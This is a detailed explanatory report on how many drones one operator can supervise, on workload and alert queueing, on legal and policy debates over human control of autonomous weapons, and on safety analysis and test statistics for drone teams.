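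The extra information improved participants' choices without slowing them down, as they answered about three seconds after the request ended whichever version they received. But in some situations with a damaged drone and an obstacle ahead, many people chose to land immediately even though an icon showed that landing was impossible. A request for help should therefore show which responses are available as well as what went wrong. The participants had nothing else to do, so a busy operator might need more time or make more mistakes.

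Explaining a whole team's behaviour is harder than explaining one drone's. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm xSwarm experts perspective* points out that the reasons may lie in complex communication between the robots and in learned models that people can't easily interpret. If five drones leave an area, five explanations could overwhelm the operator without revealing that the drones were all responding to the same message. One explanation for the group, with details of each drone available on request, would probably be more useful.

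## How many drones one person can supervise

An operator can supervise several drones only because each can fly for a while without attention. Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably on its own. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. These two times give a rough limit, called fan-out, on how many drones one operator can supervise.

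Suppose a search drone flies acceptably for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. Each cycle lasts 140 seconds and uses 20 seconds of the operator's time, so the operator has time for 140/20 = 7 drones. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

This formula comes from the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting for help:

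fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the operator in the example takes 20 seconds to notice each problem, each drone takes up 40 seconds of a 160-second cycle, and the fan-out falls from seven to four.

The second formula works best for delays during which the operator isn't helping any drone, such as the time needed to notice an alert or work out what a drone is doing. A drone may also wait because the operator is busy with another one. That wait grows with team size, so a designer can't choose a fixed value for it in advance.

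Measured fan-outs vary widely. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes tests by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* reviews work by Porat and colleagues, who found that operators with demanding control tasks could work well with two drones, but even experienced ones had trouble with three in complex settings. A fan-out therefore applies only to the task, drones and interface used to measure it.

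### Why averages mislead

Seven drones would keep the operator in the example busy every second, but only if each drone needed help just as the operator finished with the previous one. Real drones need help at irregular times. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait for help of 32 seconds with seven drones and 11 seconds with four. With seven drones, the average wait would be longer than the help itself takes, even though the operator would be idle 19% of the time.

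Larger teams have the same problem even when each drone rarely needs attention. If 20 drones each need help 2% of the time, the operator is busy about 40% of the time on average, which seems comfortable. But if the drones need help independently, the chance that two or more need it at any given moment is

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.06.

So at least one drone has to wait about 6% of the time, or three and a half minutes in every hour.

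A shared cause, such as wind or jamming, can make many more drones need help at once. Suppose gusts make all 20 drones need help 1% of the time, and each drone independently needs help another 1% of the time. The average is still about 2% per drone. Two or more drones now need help at once less often, about 3% of the time, but for a third of that time all 20 do. If the supervisor spends 20 seconds on each, the last one waits more than six minutes. If all the problems were independent, five drones would need help at once only about 0.004% of the time.

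*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own estimates. It measured how long a person spent helping one robot that was learning to handle objects, then calculated the load from ten. In a task with test tubes, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, which gives a load of 31% for ten robots. The other three tasks gave loads of 9% to 24%. These averages don't show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot might wait, and nobody tested ten robots together. The paper proposes pausing any robot that is waiting for help, but this suits a robot on a bench better than a drone, which drains its battery while hovering.

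Drones can also cause problems for one another. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown and Adams (2023) studied a swarm whose drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. Drones that had taken off together tended to return together, and they blocked one another above a small launch area. A blocked drone had to hover while it looked for a new route, which drained its battery further.

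### One commander and a swarm of 100

That swarm took part in OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that sent small drones and ground robots into mock towns at US military training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers yes. Its evidence comes from 12 shifts in November 2021, four of which used only simulated vehicles.

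The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the swarm. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan, which the commander released in stages. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as inspecting a building. Software normally chose which vehicles to send, and the vehicles planned their own routes. One building inspection used five drones, four for the walls and one for the roof. On 16 November, the eight tactics in the opening plan sent out dozens of vehicles.

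Commanding individual vehicles was much harder. Both commanders said choosing vehicles by hand increased their workload, and one called it tedious and prone to error. One also described placing a waypoint within two feet of a target as "painstaking", because the positions of both the vehicle and the target were uncertain.

To measure workload, Adams and colleagues recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these measurements into a workload score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes.

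The workload score reached overload in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%), spread across eight of the 12 shifts. During a 35-minute visit on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 16.2% of estimates showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, on a day when the radio network kept failing and before the commander had managed to launch more than two test drones. A commander's workload therefore depended on both the number of vehicles and how well the system was working.

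These scores are rough estimates. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the score came from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and random values based on its good readings filled the gaps. Stress probably raised some scores by affecting heart rate and breathing. The study had only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system, so an ordinary operator might become overloaded more often.

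The swarms behind the figure of 100 mixed real and simulated vehicles, and the counts often cover a whole shift, so the figure doesn't mean that 100 real drones were in the air at once. During the 35-minute visit, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles, many of them more than once. After 30 simulated vehicles joined, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in the rest of the shift.

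Adams and colleagues describe serious failures but don't report how many robots failed in total. On 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, drones of one older model began falling almost as soon as they launched. The commander's display was not receiving the drones' positions, so the commander could not order the rest home until the data came back. On another occasion, the positions were at least half a minute out of date.

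A second OFFSET team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, brought 274 vehicles to the same exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a single operator commanding more than 150 of them, and gives an example in which nine tactics deployed every available vehicle. However, the operator was one of about a dozen people on the team. A separate commander decided what to do next, and the operator entered the orders. An engineer monitored the robots' condition, a field officer worked on the ground, and eight or nine others helped with logistics, deployment and safety.

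The number of robots online can also be much larger than the number working on tasks. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawing-based controls that this team used. In a 2020 exercise, up to 80 robots were online, but operators gave tasks to only a few at a time, partly because of radio problems. By the 2021 exercise, normal missions started with 60 robots, and stress tests approached 100.

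### Software that suggests the next action

Another approach is to help the operator decide which problem to handle first. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* tested this in a simulated search with six drones. The drones scanned their areas automatically, but the operator had to check possible victims, deal with malfunctions and adjust settings such as flying height.

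The advising software learned from recordings of a few operators. It altered each recording, for example by changing one of the operator's actions, and simulated what would have happened. About 1,000 of these artificial missions helped train a model that predicts how useful an action will be later in the search. During a mission, the software ranked the possible actions and suggested up to three, which the operator could ignore.

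Forty people took part, mostly technology workers and computer science students. The first group searched without the software and provided recordings to train it. The second group, probably about 20 people, completed two 20-minute searches with the software and two without it. Half started with the software, which helped separate its effect from the effect of practice.

With advice from the software, operators found 20% more targets and the drones scanned 26.2% more of the area. The evidence is fairly strong for the area (p = 0.002) but weaker for targets (p = 0.04), because that test looked only for an improvement. Testing for a difference in either direction would give about 0.08. Operators changed the search settings an average of 6.75 times with advice and 2.25 times without it, so the software may have helped mainly by reminding them of options they were neglecting.

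The average workload score was 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Operators thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the software and 6.83 without it, but every search used six drones. The study is reasonable evidence that advice can make a team of six more effective, but very weak evidence that it lets one person supervise a larger team.

### FleetScape and the cost of a larger fleet

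*FleetScape* varied the number of drones. Its operators wear a headset that shows a miniature three-dimensional city on a virtual table, with the drones moving around the buildings. They can zoom in on a drone, give it new waypoints or fly it by hand while the others continue automatically.

Before the main experiment, the researchers estimated the fan-out from trials with three pilots and the expected rates of faults and other events in the simulation. Each drone would need attention about once every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds each time. This gives a fan-out of 263/24.8 = 10.6. The 263 seconds already include the interaction, so the formula doesn't need to add it. The estimate depends heavily on how often faults occur, and would fall to about 7.7 if the drones lost GPS twice as often.

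Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, in varying orders, during seven-minute building inspections. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening. The study tested only this interface, so the results show the effect of fleet size but not whether the virtual table is better than an ordinary screen.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
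|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Going from five drones to ten almost doubled the work done, but the pilots became much less aware of which drones had stopped and why. An operator who looked only at the number of points inspected would have missed this. Going from ten drones to 15 added about 100 points, or 20 per extra drone. Overload may not be the only reason for this smaller gain. The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, and 15 drones covered about 90% of them, so some drones may have been running out of work.

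With five drones, the pilots had time to improve routes, but with 15 they mostly dealt with alerts and left the rest to the software, although one pilot set waypoints before take-off to avoid trouble later. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for actual flights. One said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

*FleetScape* treats 10.6 drones as an upper bound, because radio delays, poor video and the greater risks of real flight would probably make interactions longer and more frequent. The study had only six pilots, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the rise in workload fits *From One to Many* (2024), in which people found a task harder as the number of active robots increased.

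### What lets one person supervise more drones

In the first example, either halving the interaction time or doubling the neglect time would raise the fan-out from 7 to 13. Better displays and advice can shorten interactions. Drones that can do more on their own, such as find a way around an obstacle, can go longer without help.

Commanding drones by group or by goal can have a larger effect, because one interaction serves several drones. If the operator can give five drones a new task in the same 20 seconds, the fan-out becomes seven groups, or 35 drones. This works only while the drones in a group need the same thing, since five drones with five different faults still need five interactions.

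Operators need to control both the team as a whole and individual drones. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports that people in earlier work by the same researchers performed better when they could change the team's goal as well as command individual robots. Two of the *FleetScape* pilots also wanted to group drones, for example by the building they were inspecting. The display should still make it obvious when one drone in a group has a problem the others don't.

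Filtering alerts saves the operator's attention, but it increases neglect time only if the drones can handle what the filter hides. The search drones in the advising study did this for uncertain sightings. When the vision software had low confidence in a possible victim, the drone looked more closely by itself, and the operator received an optional alert that expired. If the software's confidence rose, the drone stopped and waited for the operator. Otherwise it dismissed the sighting and moved on. Filtering by urgency also helps, since a drone with a low battery and no GPS should come before one with only a minor fault.

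A second operator helps most when both can respond to any drone. If 20 drones each need help 2% of the time and each operator supervises ten, at least one drone is waiting for a busy operator about 3% of the time. If either operator can help any drone, this falls to 0.7%. But the operators then need a clear way to claim a drone, so that they don't send it conflicting commands.

Giving each commander a fixed area makes coordination simpler. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders divided the town between them. One felt that this lowered his workload, and his workload score never reached overload. The other felt busier because he had to explain what he was doing and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary. Adams and colleagues recorded workload for only the first commander, so they can't show whether the combined workload fell.

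### Why a demonstrated team size is not a safe one

A demonstration shows that a team of a certain size can complete a task under certain conditions. The OFFSET commanders knew their system very well, and people in the field watched for danger and changed batteries. The drones that fell out of the sky fell at a closed training site. The same failure over a busy street could kill someone, even if the remaining drones finished the mission. Oregon State University quotes Adams as saying the work is a first step towards gathering more data, not proof that "everything is OK".

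Simulated teams can be much larger. Grosvenor and colleagues report coordinating simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This is evidence that their software can handle that many, but not that one person could notice and correct its mistakes in time.

To find a safe team size, designers should start with the worst event they can reasonably expect and how long each drone can wait for help. This size is separate from any legal limit on the number of drones per pilot. If jamming affects all five drones in a woodland search, and each needs 20 seconds of the operator's time within a minute, the operator can help three. The other two must hold, return or land safely by themselves, and since nobody knows in advance which two those will be, all five need that ability before takeoff.

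## Who decides on the use of force

Designers of an unarmed drone mainly have to decide where it will go if it loses its radio link. If the drone is armed, a commander also has to decide in advance whether it may attack while its operator can't reach it. Someone other than the drone has to answer for that decision. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

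### Routes, targets and weapons

A drone attack requires at least three decisions: where to fly, what to attack, and whether to release the weapon at that moment. Authority over waypoints covers only the first of these decisions.

When an operator sends an armed drone to a waypoint above a village, that order doesn't settle whether the drone may pick a target there or must wait for a person to pick one. Even after a person picks a target, the decision to release the weapon remains open, because a child might walk up to the target a minute later, or the soldiers there might surrender. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

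Waypoints are also an unreliable way to prevent an attack. An operator who distrusts a drone's choice of target can send the drone elsewhere, but it may go straight back once the operator returns control to it, and another drone may choose the same target in the meantime. The operator needs a separate command that forbids the whole team from attacking that target and stays in force after the override ends.

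The software needs the same separation. In the simulator that El Moujtahid and colleagues built, the priority list settles only conflicts over speed and direction. A weapon needs its own list of who can approve its release and who can forbid it. The airport simulation has no separate approval step for weapons. Its defenders carry electromagnetic pulse devices and win by getting close to the intruder, so steering a drone there is the same as using its weapon. This is a sensible shortcut for studying interception, but in a real system it would turn a waypoint into an order to attack, possibly without the operator realising it.

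### What makes human control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes cases in which a person presses a button when prompted by a computer, without understanding what they are authorising.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it:

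- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- Tracing: for anything the system does, at least one person involved in designing or operating it understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person at the controls. A weapon could satisfy the tracking condition with nobody watching if it reliably held fire whenever its commander would have wanted it to. A drone flown by hand could fail it if poor video hid civilians beside the target from the pilot.

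El Moujtahid and colleagues object that people may lack the knowledge to control an AI system effectively. They point to four more specific properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed as an improvement. The table applies these properties to an operator who supervises five armed drones. The drones choose the targets, and each attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within 30 seconds.

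| Property | What the veto provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations in which the team may act | Nothing | Limits that a commander sets before launch |
| Compatible representations, so that people and agents understand the situation in ways that fit together | Nothing | A display of the target, the evidence for it and the doubts about it |
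| Ability and authority to control the system | Authority to stop an attack | Enough time and attention to use it |
| An explicit link between the AI's actions and human ones | A record of each veto | A person who decided on the attacks that nobody vetoed |

An operator who has too little time may not make a decision at all. If the operator were as slow to look as in the first run of Robinson and colleagues' search experiment, 12 of 15 attacks would go ahead before anyone had looked at the target. A countdown that hurried the operator would also leave less time to examine each target.

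It would be unfair to hold the operator responsible for attacks they had no realistic chance to stop. Responsibility would have to lie with whoever deployed the drone team that way, and the tracing condition is met only if that person understood how the team would behave. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise treats users' understanding of how a weapon works as a key part of meaningful human control.

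Even with stronger controls, a veto is useful because it lets the operator act on things the agents can't detect, such as an unfamiliar sign of surrender. The mission record should distinguish "operator viewed the target and allowed the attack" from "time ran out", so that an investigator doesn't mistake a lack of response for approval.

### What US policy requires

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require a person to control it manually. The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and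 what counts as appropriate can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

The directive sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets itself, while an operator can monitor and halt the attack.
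- A lethal autonomous weapon, once active, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator.

How well a drone flies itself doesn't affect its category. A drone that plans its own route for an hour can still be semi-autonomous if a person selected its target, while one that follows an operator's waypoints exactly is an autonomous weapon if it then chooses what to attack. A 2026 bill before the U.S. Congress uses the same definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and specifies that it may find, track and identify potential targets by itself. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, such as those used for search or supply flights.

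For the weapons it does cover, the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. The operator also needs adequate training and a display that a trained person can readily understand. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the system has to go through testing again, so a team that retrains its agents on recorded overrides would need to test them again before using them.

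Certain systems also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver.

The department last revised the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, updated in March 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* orders a new revision within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. It gives the rapid development of AI as the reason for the reviews, and calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The January 2023 text applies until the department issues a replacement, so anyone designing a system for the US military should check for one.

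The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to review and certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without human supervision before it enters service. It would also let operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability or its interface without fear of reprisal.

### Where the UN talks stand

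A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two sessions in 2026, the second ending on 4 September. The group adopted a report by consensus that day.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that what matters is what the system can do, not what its designers meant it for. By that reading, a team that attacks unless an operator objects is an autonomous weapon, even if the operator is watching.

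The chair also explained that a system falls outside the description if the people carrying out an attack pick out a particular formation, because they have then determined a specific group of targets. The description still applies if they name only a class of targets and the system chooses among them.

In the legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the wording may cover too much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon. The final text requires only that they operate together. In a team that mixes armed and unarmed drones, an unarmed scout that sends images to an armed drone might therefore count as part of a weapon, and states might have to include it in their legal reviews.

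The report requires human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law, but omits the word "meaningful". The title of one discussion held alongside the September session referred to a retreat from the word. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase. Governments were still far apart at a meeting a week later, as the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows. Russia considered human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, and saw no need for further restrictions. Austria said that the report fell well short of its hopes and that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. At the March session, the United States had opposed fixed thresholds for human control, according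 to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate at the review conference in November, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can prevent an agreement. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. In the meantime, existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but no treaty specifies how much control a person must have over them.

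### Choosing a target inside an area drawn by a person

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and struck a target by itself. A person had decided where it could attack by drawing the map it relied on.

If an operator draws an area and the drone selects the target within it, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the US definitions. A person is on the loop if they can watch the attack and halt it, and an operator who draws a boundary may or may not be able to do this. On the UN chair's reading, a system that chooses from a class of targets inside the boundary could still fit the description.

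How much a person decides by marking out an area for the drone depends on what the area contains. Someone who draws a line around a single tank in an empty field has come close to choosing the target, at least until something else enters the field. The person decides far less if the area is a town, because the drone then makes nearly all the decisions about what to attack.

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced software designed to let one operator direct a mixed group of machines. The number of machines one person directs does not determine which attacks that person must approve. What needs approval can also differ from one machine to the next. An unarmed scout could choose its own route and report what it finds, while an armed drone waits for approval to attack.

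### Does a person have to approve every strike?

One argument for requiring approval is the legal duty to verify a target before attacking it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that the US military's legal manual requires confirmation that the object of an attack is the intended target. People can fully meet this duty before launch if an operator selects the target, but not if the drone selects it later, because they can't have checked that particular target in advance. A timed veto doesn't solve this, because it allows an attack to proceed even if the operator never looked at the target.

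Human approval can become a formality, and a weapon that needs it is useless once its communications link fails. Supporters of autonomy add that software might make fewer mistakes than people do. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automation can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That argument justifies testing such software, but it doesn't show that a particular drone can distinguish fighters from civilians. To keep approval from becoming routine, militaries should give operators fewer other decisions while leaving them the decision to use force. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites two British defence scientists, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, who want systems to require human input at specific steps of an attack. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli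 goes further than current US policy and argues that the Department of Defense should adopt meaningful human control.

Others argue that a person can exercise enough control by setting limits beforehand. Türkiye interprets the report as permitting autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised. This argument is most convincing when the limits are narrow. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre of an area about once an hour. A drone with permission to attack within 1 square kilometre for ten minutes would encounter one of these vehicles on about one mission in six. With 25 square kilometres and two hours, it would encounter about 50 per mission. A commander can check the smaller area just before launch and reasonably expect it to stay the same, but nobody can do that for the larger one.

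The safety of limits set before a mission also depends on the kind of target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object throughout a mission, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon, and a soldier who was a lawful target may be wounded or trying to surrender. The proposed restrictions would make limits set beforehand much safer, although a strike on a tank could still kill a civilian standing next to it.

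A third argument is that speed and jamming make the operator's veto nominal. This is often true, since an operator who needs 15 seconds can't stop an attack that takes five. It is a reason not to rely on the veto, but people can still make the decision earlier. If an operator selects a target before launch, the drone can attack it without a link and remain a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definitions. The operator then has to accept that nobody can call off the attack, which is reasonable when the target is a warship at sea but much harder to justify when it is a house.

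Jamming is more of a problem when the drones are supposed to find targets that nobody has selected. One of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons is that they can keep fighting without communications, so a team that stops attacking when it loses contact gives up much of that advantage. If the operator has only a veto, the team's permission to attack such targets should still end when the link is lost, like the permission to drop a parcel. An enemy could then prevent some attacks by jamming. A commander who will not accept this has to set limits within which the drones may attack unsupervised, and take responsibility for whatever they attack there.

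## Testing the system and getting permission to fly it

Anyone who takes responsibility for a drone team needs evidence of what happens when its people and software misinterpret each other. Testing each part separately doesn't provide this. Even if the waypoint follower and the search agent both work perfectly, the team can miss a stretch of woodland because the operator expected the software to cover it and the software had left it for the operator.

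System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an MIT method for finding this kind of problem. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone or something gives the wrong command, often because of a mistaken belief about the situation. An extension called STPA-Coordination covers control shared by several people or machines. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2026) applied it to teams of people and autonomous systems in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*.

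Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used the extension to study a five-day course for military drone operators in Norway. The trainees had a day and a half of classes, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of real flying, with up to three drones each. They alternated between two roles. A mission operator assigned tasks, while a vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes, then followed four steps:

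1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Map who controls what, including the people, the drones and their software.
3. Look for unsafe commands, using a list of nine elements of coordination such as authority, communication and predictability.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write design requirements to prevent it.

Trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when they were swapping roles, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure whether a drone would continue an earlier task.

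These findings are useful, but the study is weak evidence that STPA-Coordination works better than other methods. Stensrud and colleagues say it made their analysis more complete than less structured methods could, but they report no comparison with another method. They also give no before-and-after measurements to support their claim that the resulting changes improved coordination.

### A forgotten waypoint

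To see how the four steps apply, suppose the operator in the woodland search sends a drone to hover over a clearing so they can look at a warm shape. Another drone then reports a low battery. The operator deals with that and forgets the first drone, which keeps hovering because nobody has released it.

The loss is that the team doesn't find the walker in time. The hazard is that part of the search area goes unsearched while everyone believes a drone has covered it. If each drone films a strip 40 metres wide at 10 metres a second, it covers 2.4 hectares a minute, so five drones can search 240 hectares in 20 minutes. If one of them hovers for ten of those minutes, 24 hectares remain unsearched. If the walker is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, there is a 10% chance that they are in the part the team missed.

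The map of control shows why nobody notices that the drone is missing from its area. The operator's waypoint overrides the agent's route, so the agent can't take the drone back. The other agents still count the drone as a working member of the team. The operator could correct this, but the display shows a healthy drone where they sent it.

STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to a waypoint, they are:

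- The operator doesn't set one when a drone needs it.
- The operator sets one that causes harm, such as sending away the only drone near the walker.
- The waypoint comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The waypoint ends too soon or stays in force too long.

The forgotten waypoint belongs in the last group. It can stay active too long for several reasons, and each reason needs its own fix and test.

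| Cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator forgets a hovering drone | Every hold has a time limit and a visible countdown | Raise an alert on another drone just after the hold begins |
| Wind keeps the drone from its waypoint | Waypoints expire even if the drone never arrives | Simulate a headwind as fast as the drone |
| Teammates assume the area is covered | Software marks ground as searched only after a drone has filmed it | Divert one drone and compare the map with the video |
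| Two operators each expect the other to release the drone | Each waypoint has one named owner | Change operators while the drone is hovering |

A fix can also create a new hazard. If the operator moved the drone out of a helicopter's way, a time limit on that command could send the drone straight back when it expired. The analysis therefore has to treat the new time limit as a command in its own right.

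### A test plan

Engineers should do most of the testing in a simulator, where failures do no damage. They should then repeat a sample of the tests in flight, over empty ground and with safety pilots, to check that the simulator is realistic. If a real drone needs 17 metres to stop and the simulated one needs 12.5, they have to correct the simulator and repeat any test that depended on braking.

**Matched runs.** Each simulated mission runs twice under identical conditions, once with an override and once without, as in Conrad and colleagues' experiment. Designers should count both the missions that an override rescues and those it spoils. If overrides spoil 24 missions and rescue 10 in 200 pairs, the net loss is 14 missions, which lowers the success rate by 7 percentage points. If overrides made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

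Testers can't repeat the same gust of wind in real flights, but they can choose at random which flights will include an override and compare the two groups. This takes more flights than repeating identical conditions would, because the groups will also differ by chance.

Testers should recruit operators who had no part in the project, because the developers already know what every symbol means and which faults to expect. Some of these operators should get only brief instructions, to show whether the display makes sense by itself. Others should get the same training as real operators, and their results should be used to set team sizes. To avoid the problems with the airport study, half of each group should start with the harder task, and the testers should report how many people dropped out.

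Tests should present operators with one, two and then five alerts at once, at unpredictable times. Some alerts should be false, so that operators can't do well by approving everything. Testers should measure how often the operator gives a correct command before the deadline, and how long the last drone waits. In one run, the operator should never respond. If any drone then becomes dangerous, the design depends on the operator more than an on-the-loop system should.

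**A lost link during an override.** The result depends on when the link fails, so testers should cut it at several points:

| When the link fails | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Before the waypoint reaches the drone | The drone follows its lost-link plan, and the display shows that it has not acknowledged the waypoint |
| On the way to the waypoint | The drone finishes the waypoint if it is still valid, then follows its lost-link plan |
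| While it hovers for the operator to watch the video | The drone stops waiting and follows its lost-link plan |
| While it waits for the operator to confirm handback | The drone follows its lost-link plan |
| In one direction only | Video still arrives, but the display warns that commands are not getting through |

The testers should also send several conflicting waypoints while the link is down, then restore the link and check that the drone ignores the outdated ones.

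These tests should also cover combinations of events, such as one drone losing its link while two others have alerts. Testers need to write down what counts as a failure before they start, or they may be tempted to decide afterwards that a drone that stopped 3 metres outside its area was close enough.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a team completes 299 overrides in a row without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be

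0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The record therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system is safe. It means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

For a clean record, a handy approximation is that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. Tighter limits quickly become expensive:

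| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one override fails, the testers need 473 trials in total to support the same 1% limit. They have to choose the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand. Suppose a company runs a batch of 299, finds a failure, makes a change that doesn't help and starts again. If it keeps repeating this, it has about a 40% chance of getting a batch with no failures within ten attempts, even with a true failure rate of 1%.

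The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers make ten overrides on each of 30 flights, and whether the overrides fail depends entirely on that day's wind, they have 30 independent trials instead of 300. A record with no failures then supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

The trials must also represent real use. Suppose 10% of real overrides happen in strong gusts, and a fifth of those fail, while all the others succeed. The overall failure rate is 2%, but testing only in calm weather would reveal none of the failures. It is safer to test and report each important condition separately. Changing the software, particularly by retraining the agent, can also make old results irrelevant.

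Whether 1% is good enough depends on what a failure does. A search team that makes 20 overrides a day would have a failure about every five days. That might be tolerable if the failure meant searching a strip of woodland twice, but not if it meant a drone falling on someone.

### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, drones collided during a holiday light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The show was designed for 500 four-propeller drones weighing about a kilogram each. The accident shows how a small mistake in the setup can affect a whole team, but it reveals little about agents because the drones followed planned paths instead of a learned policy.

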